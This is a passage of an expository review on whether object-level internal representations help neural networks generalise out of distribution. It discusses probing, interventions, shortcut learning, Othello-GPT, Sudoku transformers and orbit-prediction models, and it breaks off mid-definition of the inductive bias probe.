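# Do object-level representations make neural reasoning models generalise out of distribution?

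## The question and the evidence that could answer it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. When the network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers train such networks on reasoning tasks like continuing a board game, solving a maze or answering questions about a picture. They usually don't specify what the activations should represent, but some come to track objects in the task and their properties, such as the piece on a given square or the colour of a given block. Some designers instead give the network a separate vector, called a slot, for each object.

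If a network's internal variables match real objects and their properties, one might expect it to keep working on tasks it wasn't trained on, because it seems to have learned how its environment works.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, defend the related claim that a model generalises outside its training data only when it computes with a representation structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This claim makes structural equivalence necessary for generalisation but doesn't say it is sufficient. The requirement also covers the whole path from input to answer, so a network with perfect object variables would fail it if its rule for using them were only approximate.

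The question also matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. If the concepts inside a network match the things people talk about, and keep matching in unfamiliar situations, people could check what a system is tracking and state goals in those terms. The optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (John Wentworth, 2021) proposes a programme of tests for it. The hypothesis holds that the physical world contains subsystems whose influence on distant things can be summarised briefly. For example, a gear consists of countless atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. According to the hypothesis, these subsystems are the objects and categories that people recognise, and a wide range of AI architectures will learn them too.

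*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, questions its progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. Any convergence between networks may instead arise because they train on the same human photographs and text. Even if the hypothesis is right, it predicts only that networks learn the objects, not what they do with them on unfamiliar input.

### Object-level grounding

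Object-level grounding is a reliable match between parts of a model's internal state and particular objects in the environment, together with their properties. The match must be to particular objects because different scenes can contain the same properties. For example, a red sphere beside a blue cube has the same four properties as a blue sphere beside a red cube. A network that represents only "red, blue, sphere, cube" does not represent which colour belongs to which shape.

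Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a formal definition that comes close. Their term is "world model", by which they mean an internal model of the current state of an environment; many other writers also require a model of how the state changes. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha$ the observation that turns it into an input (a camera, say), and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. Let $\varphi(w)$ be a simplified description of the world, such as a list of objects with their shapes and colours. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$, typically a linear one, recovers the description from the activations:

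$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In practice the two sides agree only approximately. The function $g$ has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the description itself. Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. An equally simple function of the raw input must not give the description, because that would mean the data already contained it. A simple function of the output must not give it either, because that would mean the training task directly required it.

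Nobody can check the equation for every state of the world, so researchers check it on a sample. Li and colleagues call a match that holds only for a subset of world states a local world model, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. A grounded network can therefore fail on unfamiliar input in two ways. Either its activations no longer follow the objects, or they still do but the later layers compute the wrong answer from them. Both failures lower accuracy, so researchers can't distinguish them by accuracy alone.

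### Distribution shifts and dataset shortcuts

Test inputs are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, sampled in the same way. They are out of distribution when they differ in some stated respect. It's important to state the respect, since a network can cope with one change and collapse under another. The changes that matter most for reasoning models are these:

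- New combinations. Training covered each property separately, and the test puts them together in new ways. A test set of this kind is a compositional split.
- New values. A property leaves its training range, as with a block twice as large as any in the training images.
- More objects or more steps. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, distinguish this from mere length: a long row of identical letters is easy to process, while a short logic puzzle can take many inferences.
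- New rules. The objects stay the same and the relation between objects and answer changes.
- New tasks. The question changes while the environment stays the same, for instance from detecting cubes to counting them.

Even with good object variables, a network can fail on values outside its training range. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so the functions they compute are made of straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues describe what happens when such a network learns a curve such as $y = x^2$. Inside the training range, the pieces can follow the curve closely. Outside it, the network continues along its last straight piece while the curve bends away. So a network could encode the side of a square correctly and still get the area badly wrong for any square much larger than those in training.

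A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it fails when the link between feature and answer breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions varied, because it had used location and ignored shape.

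The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is among their patients. Ordinary overfitting shows up on any fresh test set. A shortcut survives a fresh test set from the same source, which is why a high benchmark score can't rule one out. (A reasoning shortcut is a different failure, in which a network attaches the wrong meanings to its internal concepts and still gets correct answers under the logical rules used in training.)

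### Red cubes and blue spheres

Suppose someone makes a dataset to train a model to answer whether an object is a cube. The training images show only red cubes, labelled "yes", and blue spheres, labelled "no". The test images show blue cubes and red spheres in equal numbers. At least four rules fit the training data perfectly.

| Rule for answering "yes" | Training accuracy | Blue cube (correct: yes) | Red sphere (correct: no) | Test accuracy |
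|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a cube | 100% | yes | no | 100% |
| It is red | 100% | no | yes | 0% |
| It is red and a cube | 100% | no | no | 50% |
| It is red or a cube | 100% | yes | yes | 50% |

These rules give the same training accuracy, and adding a million more red cubes and blue spheres would not change that. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons, where nothing in the training data allows a network to infer which rule people intended. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn when several fit the data.

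Better training data eliminates some wrong rules, but often fewer than one would hope. Adding red spheres with the answer "no" eliminates the rules "red" and "red or a cube". The rule "red and a cube" still fits every training image, but it gets every blue cube wrong.

Suppose the network has perfect object-level grounding, with a separate and accurate record of each object's shape and colour. All four rules remain available, and the record makes "red" as easy to compute as "cube". The main reason to doubt that grounding by itself produces generalisation is that it supplies the variable the right rule needs without selecting that rule. Grounding might still help, either because object structure shifts the inductive bias towards better rules, or because it lets a network reuse a good rule on new combinations once the data have excluded the bad ones. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether it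 does.

### Reading the property out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the environment from a model's activations. In the linear case, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, the probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

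Here $g$ is a fixed function that turns scores into probabilities. High accuracy on fresh examples means that the activations contain information about the property. Researchers have disagreed for years about what else it shows; *Probing Classifiers* (2021) already noted that they interpreted high accuracy in several different ways.

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, not because the network represents the property being probed. The usual check is a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If the probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its success is weak evidence about the network.

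A probe can also detect a property that correlates with the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations encode which word is present. In the block world, a "cube" probe trained on red cubes and blue spheres can score 100% by reading colour, and only tests on blue cubes and red spheres will reveal the error.

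Even when a probe accurately decodes information from a network, the network may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model gave the wrong answer. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times chance.

### Changing the internal state

An intervention tests for use. Researchers change a model's internal state on purpose and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can remove a property, for example by deleting the component of the activations that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

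$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Researchers can also patch activations, which means copying them from one input into the network's processing of another. In the block world, they can copy activations from a blue cube into the run on a blue sphere. Colour stays constant, so if the answer changes to "yes", the network relies on something that differs between cubes and spheres. A patch from a red cube would change both shape and colour, so it couldn't show which of them the network relies on.

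If performance survives the removal of a property, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another path. Positive results need controls because a crude edit can disturb much more than its target. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for networks that predict how a situation unfolds. The edit has to start the intended course of events, and the result has to differ from the results of making no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

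*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such controls matter. Quirke studied attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text, while the model Qwen2.5-7B did arithmetic with clock times. Switching off five selected heads clearly damaged performance. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and the type of task could be read from the selected heads. By the usual standards, these results were enough to identify the heads' function. Quirke then moved the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, where it should have pushed the model towards adding. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but an activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338.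 The activation carried over general context, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

Even an intervention that passes every control shows only that changing a model's internal state changes its behaviour under the tested conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* and argue that a claim about new kinds of input needs further evidence or assumptions.

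Some evidence suggests that how a model gets from its activations to an answer matters more for generalisation than the activations themselves. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by their accuracy on pictures in a style absent from their training data. Three standard measures of similarity between activations correlated with that ranking at 0.14, 0.23 and 0.58. A score that compared circuits, the sparse sets of neurons and connections behind each prediction, correlated at 0.88. The study tested classification of pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about object-level grounding.

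### Transfer to a new task

Transfer here means success on a new task that depends on the same environmental state as the training task. (Quirke uses the word for moving an activation between prompts, which is a kind of intervention.) *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) justifies testing for transfer on the grounds that a model that has learned the true state of its world should adapt easily to new tasks about that world, because they are close to what it already computes. For example, a network that tracks shape should need only a few examples to learn to count cubes.

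The right baseline is an untrained network given the same few examples, because with enough examples any capable network will learn to count cubes from scratch. The old shortcut must also fail on the new task. If all the cubes in the counting task are red, a network that tracks only colour will transfer well.

### Beating a matched control

Probes, interventions and transfer can all succeed in a network that would have generalised just as well without object structure. To find out whether the structure helps, researchers need a matched control, a model with the same data, size and compute but without the object structure under test. They then test both models under a distribution shift that breaks the known shortcuts. In the block world, they would train a network with slots and one without on the same images, then test both on blue cubes and red spheres.

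Matching models for a fair comparison is difficult because the way a model spends its compute can by itself change the result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one large network did worse out of distribution than a set of narrower networks with the same total compute. A convincing comparison also needs several training runs of each model, because single runs are unreliable. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks with different training histories through a shared final phase of training. In 16 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations still differed and they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

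The control must also differ from the tested model only in object structure. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the location shortcut in their star-and-moon task. Such a network would do better than the original on the shifted test without representing objects. A researcher who compared a convolutional model with slots to a non-convolutional model without them could mistakenly attribute that improvement to the slots.

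Geirhos and colleagues also recommend testing baselines that lack what the task supposedly requires, such as a model that answers questions about a film without receiving the film as input. If the baseline scores well, the benchmark does not measure the ability it is named for. As a rule of thumb, they credit a model with a high-level ability only when shortcut learning can't adequately explain the result, which rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model has that ability.

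When a model outperforms a good control, the comparison rules out only the shortcuts that someone thought to control for. It also doesn't show why the model did better. To find out, researchers have to repeat the probes and interventions on the shifted inputs, but most run them only on inputs that resemble the training data.

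## Board-game models that encode the state of the board

Networks trained on Othello are the standard example of networks that develop an internal record of objects without being trained to. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which depend on the whole history of the game.

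Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on records of such games and called it Othello-GPT. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later proposed the formal definition of a world model.)

### A network that sees only moves

Othello-GPT receives a game as a list of squares, such as E3 or A4, in the order they were played. It is never given the board, the colours or the rules. Each of the 60 playable squares is an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show which squares are neighbours. At each point in the game, the network assigns a probability to every possible next move, and training adjusts its weights to make the move actually played more probable. The network has eight layers, each of which represents each move with 512 numbers.

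Li and colleagues trained one network on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic games contain no strategy to copy, so only the rules help the network predict the next move. The top prediction of the network trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

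"Emergent World Representations" reports a check for memorisation in which a new network was trained without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%. This rules out memorised games as the explanation, but the shift is narrow because different openings can lead to the same position, and the discs form the same kinds of lines after any opening.

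### Reading out the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to read from the activations whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the nonlinear probes might have computed the board state themselves rather than read it from the network.

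Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by changing the labels. Their linear probes classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

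The relabelling matters because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that records "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules. To get "black" from this record, a probe has to combine it with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. No linear function of the two can do that. The network's variables did match the objects on the board, but researchers had looked for each piece's colour when the network recorded whose piece it was.

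How much of the 99.6% is news about the network? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a simple classifier does if it knows which player placed each disc but never works out which discs changed colour. It got 80% of squares right with black and white labels and 81% with "mine" and "yours". Garg calls such a score the floor and rescales probe accuracy so that 0 is the floor and 1 is a perfect board. The linear black-and-white probe comes out below zero:

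$$\frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

The "mine" and "yours" probe scores 92% of the way from floor to ceiling, so it detects the effect of flips. Correcting for the floor matters more for shallow networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello network. But in Nanda and colleagues' eight-layer network, the first probe they list scored 90.9%, which is only about halfway from Garg's floor to a perfect board.

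### Editing the board

Probes don't show that the network uses the board, so both teams edited it. Li and colleagues picked one disc, specified the board $B'$ on which it had the other colour, and nudged the activations $x$ until the probe read $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output $p(x)$ and the intended board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because an unedited layer would reintroduce the old board. Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer, $x' = x + \alpha p_d$, where $p_d$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

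If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ most probable moves should be exactly those. The score is the number of illegal moves in the network's top $N$ plus the number of legal moves missing from it.

| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
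| Flip a disc by adding a linear direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a linear direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The simpler linear edit worked about as well as the earlier method. Both studies compared their edits only with making no edit, which is a weak control. But the edits had to produce a specific new set of legal moves, and random damage would be very unlikely to do that.

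The boards that legal play can't reach are the closest these experiments come to an out-of-distribution test. But the edit overwrites the board after the network has computed it, so the result concerns only the step from board to moves. It doesn't show that the network would build the right board from an unfamiliar sequence of moves. The boards are also less strange than they sound, because each differs by only one disc from the board the network had computed. A move's legality depends on particular lines of discs, and all the lines on an impossible board can be familiar.

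The network also doesn't always use its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the represented board still worked at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network uses more than one method to find legal moves.

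### More models and more rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same games, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic set, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is a larger increase than the single-move results would suggest, because a model that represented the board and the rules correctly should predict the second move about as accurately as the first.

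They also looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, and report similarities of up to 99%. They consider this stronger evidence than probing that the models encode the board. It is weaker in one important respect, because the map relates the models only to each other, not to the board. Models trained on identical games could also be similar because they learned the same shortcuts.

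In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on an equal mixture of standard Othello and a variant, so that the same moves could imply two different boards. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear and a move is legal next to any disc of the player's own. Edits made with the standard game's probe worked nearly as well on the variants as edits made with the variants' own probes, so the networks reused one format for the board across different rules. However, each network had trained on both of its games, so this result is within the training distribution and doesn't show transfer to a new game.

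The same study contains a rare measurement of a board representation out of distribution. Some move sequences are legal in both standard Othello and DelFlank, but random DelFlank play rarely produces long ones. Chawla and colleagues expected at most about one that extends beyond move 12 in 20 million training games. On such sequences, the probe for the DelFlank board fell to about 67% accuracy at layer 5, while the probe for the standard board stayed at about 99%. Steering the layer 2 activations towards DelFlank brought the DelFlank probe's layer-5 accuracy back up to 77%.

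This doesn't necessarily hurt the network's predictions, since a long sequence of this kind almost certainly comes from a standard game. But the network largely failed to track a board that it tracks accurately in ordinary DelFlank games, where training had made doing so useful.

### A bag of heuristics

A model could compute the exact board using a general procedure for flipping discs or a large collection of local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a research programme in the summer of 2024, argues for local rules. In one example, a neuron responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". If B4 or C4 is "mine", the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct it. The neuron doesn't detect the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

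The model seems to get from the board to legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about 75% of them, the report found a neuron in the middle layers that almost perfectly detects either the pattern or a small group of patterns permitting the same move.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that pattern permits. For squares outside the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern did.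 The effect was therefore specific to the pattern, but in most positions other mechanisms kept the probability above that threshold. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind.

This account is compatible with the board representation, though people sometimes present it as a refutation. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a network represents the board if a simple function can recover the board from its activations, however the network computed them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that heuristics and higher-level representations generally coexist in a model. They cite a criterion under which an internal state represents something if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the system exploits it in a way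 that explains success. The editing experiments are good evidence that the Othello model's board representation meets this criterion, even if it is built from heuristics.

"Many local rules" and "one algorithm" may not be alternatives. A comment on the heuristics report gives the example of a fast circuit for adding numbers, which is made of many simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. Another comment points out that Othello-GPT can't update a full board state move by move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Something like a large set of parallel local checks may be close to the best this architecture can do.

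The difference matters for generalisation because a flipping procedure that works anywhere on the board would handle rare arrangements of discs as well as common ones, while a collection of local rules would handle a rare arrangement only if training had produced rules that cover it. Yuan and Søgaard's error rates are weak evidence for local rules. With 2 million synthetic games, their models still chose illegal moves between 7.6% and 16.6% of the time, and only the full set of about 20 million brought this below 0.1%. The evidence is weak because a network might also learn a single general procedure slowly.

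Probing each square separately also can't show whether a network will generalise. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that independent probes ignore the distinction between squares and colours. A network could encode "A4 is mine" and "B4 is mine" perfectly without any shared component for "mine" that it could reuse. The most direct test would be to run the network on legal games chosen for their rare arrangements of discs, but none of these studies did so.

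### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

A network's internal objects are not always the ones people see, as squares and discs are in Othello. They differ in Sudoku, where the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit once.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. They presented each puzzle as a sequence of placements, including a solving program's guesses and reversals. The model completed 97.5% of unseen grids correctly.

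Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. This makes sense because whether a 7 can go in an empty cell depends on whether that cell's row, column or box already has a 7, not on which cell holds it.

To test whether the model uses these variables, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the placement it was about to make and edited the activations as if the digit were already in that row, column and box. The model's top choice changed in about 99% of cases. The same edit at the earliest layer tested also changed it in about 99% of cases, although their probes indicate that the row, column and box code forms only around the fourth layer. Without a comparison to equally large edits in random directions, it's hard to say how much of the effect depends on the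 edit's meaning.

A later experiment has a better control. In the last layer, 91 neurons respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, switching off the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 but had little effect on the score of the other cell's digit.

The study also shows that a probe can fail out of distribution while the representation is intact. Probes trained on the starting grid became steadily less accurate as the grid filled up, until they were almost always wrong about at least one row, column or box. But the same probe directions still separated "present" from "absent" almost perfectly. The cut-off between them had moved, because most digits are present in a nearly full grid. The same problem could explain the DelFlank result, although the partial recovery after the edit at layer 2 suggests that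 the activations really had changed.

The Sudoku tests show what the model represents, but they all used puzzles from the same source as the training set, so they don't show whether representing the board by row, column and box helps on a different kind of puzzle.

### When a linear probe succeeds without a linear representation

Much of the evidence so far assumes that if a linear probe can read a property from a network's activations, the network must have organised them around that property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) dispute this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They argue that if a network has enough units, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from its activations, even if its weights are random. In their simulation, an untrained network needed only about 100 units for a linear probe to recover two hidden variables almost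 perfectly.

They contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which the activations $f(x)$ consist mostly of a linear image of the variables:

$$f(x) = W\tilde{z}(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $\tilde{z}$ contains the true variables, such as the positions of objects, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. $W$ and $\mu$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the activations. In a linear world model, $\varepsilon$ is small. A linear probe can succeed even when $\varepsilon$ is very large, because the probe doesn't use it. Later layers may use $\varepsilon$, so it could determine how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

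Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to tell the cases apart. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around, predicting the activations from the variables and measuring the share of variance explained:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

In the simulation, this measure was about 0.2 for a wide random network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe was close to perfect on all three. A few variables can't explain everything in a network with many active directions, so the result is best read as a share of the highest value those variables could reach.

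Spectral concentration finds the directions in which the activations vary most and measures how far those directions are linear functions of the variables. In the most familiar diagnostic, out-of-distribution generalisation, researchers train a probe under one condition and test it under another with the same underlying variables. These diagnostics can rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables if the score is low, but they can't prove one.

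For the vision experiments, the researchers drew scenes of four people and two animals in two visual styles. They then tried to recover the positions from DINOv3-B/16, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and from the same architecture with random weights.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
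| Variance explained in the 32 leading directions, equally weighted | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Pretraining clearly added structure, but the model is still far from a linear world model. Even the transfer result is weaker than its correlation of 0.65 suggests, because correlation ignores errors of scale. Rescaling the probe's output to suit the new style gave an $R^2$ of only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

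Better probe scores did not go with higher reverse predictivity. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher probe score than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but lower reverse predictivity (0.169 against 0.257). On photographs of faces, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the attainable share, while models with random weights reached 7% to 11%. On two standard sets of simple rendered objects, however, random networks had higher reverse predictivity than pretrained ones, so the measure depends heavily on the data.

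Kutluozen and colleagues name board-state probes as a candidate for future tests, so there are no results for Othello yet. The simplest version of their worry doesn't apply, because Nanda and colleagues also probed a network with random weights and accuracy was only about 35%, so 512 arbitrary features aren't enough to recover the board. It is unknown whether the board accounts for most of the variance in Othello-GPT. It may well not, since the network also tracks flips and hundreds of local patterns, but the network could still rely on the board even if the score were low. The more worrying possibility is that edits along a probe's direction work on ordinary inputs but degrade under a distribution shift. Kutluozen and colleagues expect this of representations that fail the diagnostics, but haven't tested it.

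### Board games and the four kinds of evidence

Probes and interventions on Othello-GPT provide strong evidence, except about unusual games. The evidence on transfer is much weaker. An obvious test of transfer would be to give a trained network and an untrained one a few examples of a new question about the same board, such as which player has more discs. The work on probes, edits and heuristics didn't include such a test, but *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* introduced one of this general kind, the inductive bias probe, and applied it to Othello.

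Othello-GPT has no matched control, which would be a similar trained network without a board representation. The untrained network is only a baseline for the probes, so it can't show whether a board helps a trained network generalise. A matched control is hard to make because the board representation emerges from training, so researchers can't simply leave it out as they could leave out slots. They could train a second network on the same games with a penalty whenever a probe can read the board, then compare both networks on legal games full of rare arrangements. The penalty might also damage other things the network learns, or merely hide the board from that probe, so researchers would need to check for both. If the second network lacked a board and still made as few errors as the first, the board would not be what makes Othello-GPT generalise.

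## Orbit-prediction models and Newton's law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's laws give almost the same predictions, but they can also be used to calculate things that ellipses alone can't, such as how hard the Sun pulls on each planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests whether a transformer trained to predict orbits has also learned Newtonian mechanics. If the transformer's internal state contains the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, a few examples should be enough to train it to output forces.

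### Predicting the next position

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star. They modelled the orbits' shapes on those of known planets outside our solar system and left out the planets' weak pull on each other. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions, either a week or six months apart. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next position as a pair of bins.

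On systems it had never seen, its mean squared error was far below that of two simple baselines:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
| Repeat the previous position | 0.000116 | 0.000137 | 0.0404 |
| Transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.000000016 | 0.000037 |

### Learning forces from a few labels

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$, where $G$ is a constant and $\mathbf{e}_r$ is the direction of the line between them:

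$$\mathbf{F} = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}\,\mathbf{e}_r$$

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer, training all its weights further to predict force. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the true force at 1% of the points. The transformer's predictions at the other points were poor. As a check, they gave the same labels to an "oracle", a simple method that uses the true masses, positions and velocities to find the most similar labelled cases and copy their answer. The oracle predicted the forces well, so the labels contained enough information for the task.

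They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force across 10,000 systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The regression gave a different formula for each of five samples of test points, and none was close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three didn't include distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

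Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. It's doubtful that the formulas show this. They call the samples different galaxies, but each was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits well, small changes in the data can change which bad formula fits best. The oracle shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but not that it gives stable results on inaccurate ones.

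The task also required the planet's mass, which orbits barely reveal. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a massive star. A network therefore doesn't need to estimate the planet's mass to predict its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The lack of information about mass also can't explain the poor results for our solar system, because there they rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1. It also can't easily explain why the predictions of a second network, which they trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, gave $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

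### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of the state. To test many functions at once, Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe. It evaluates a network by how the network learns, unlike the probes in earlier sections, which read information from the activations.

Researchers first postulate a state $\phi(x)$ for each input $x$, such as the board that a list of Othello moves produces. They make a small dataset $D$ whose outputs depend only on the state, fine-tune a copy of the network on it, and record the resulting predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ on other inputs. They repeat this with many datasets. When the outputs are 0 or 1, two scores summarise the results. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction:

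$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat{m}_D(X_i), \hat{m}_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(a,b)$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over datasets and pairs of inputs. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often two inputs in different states get different predictions:

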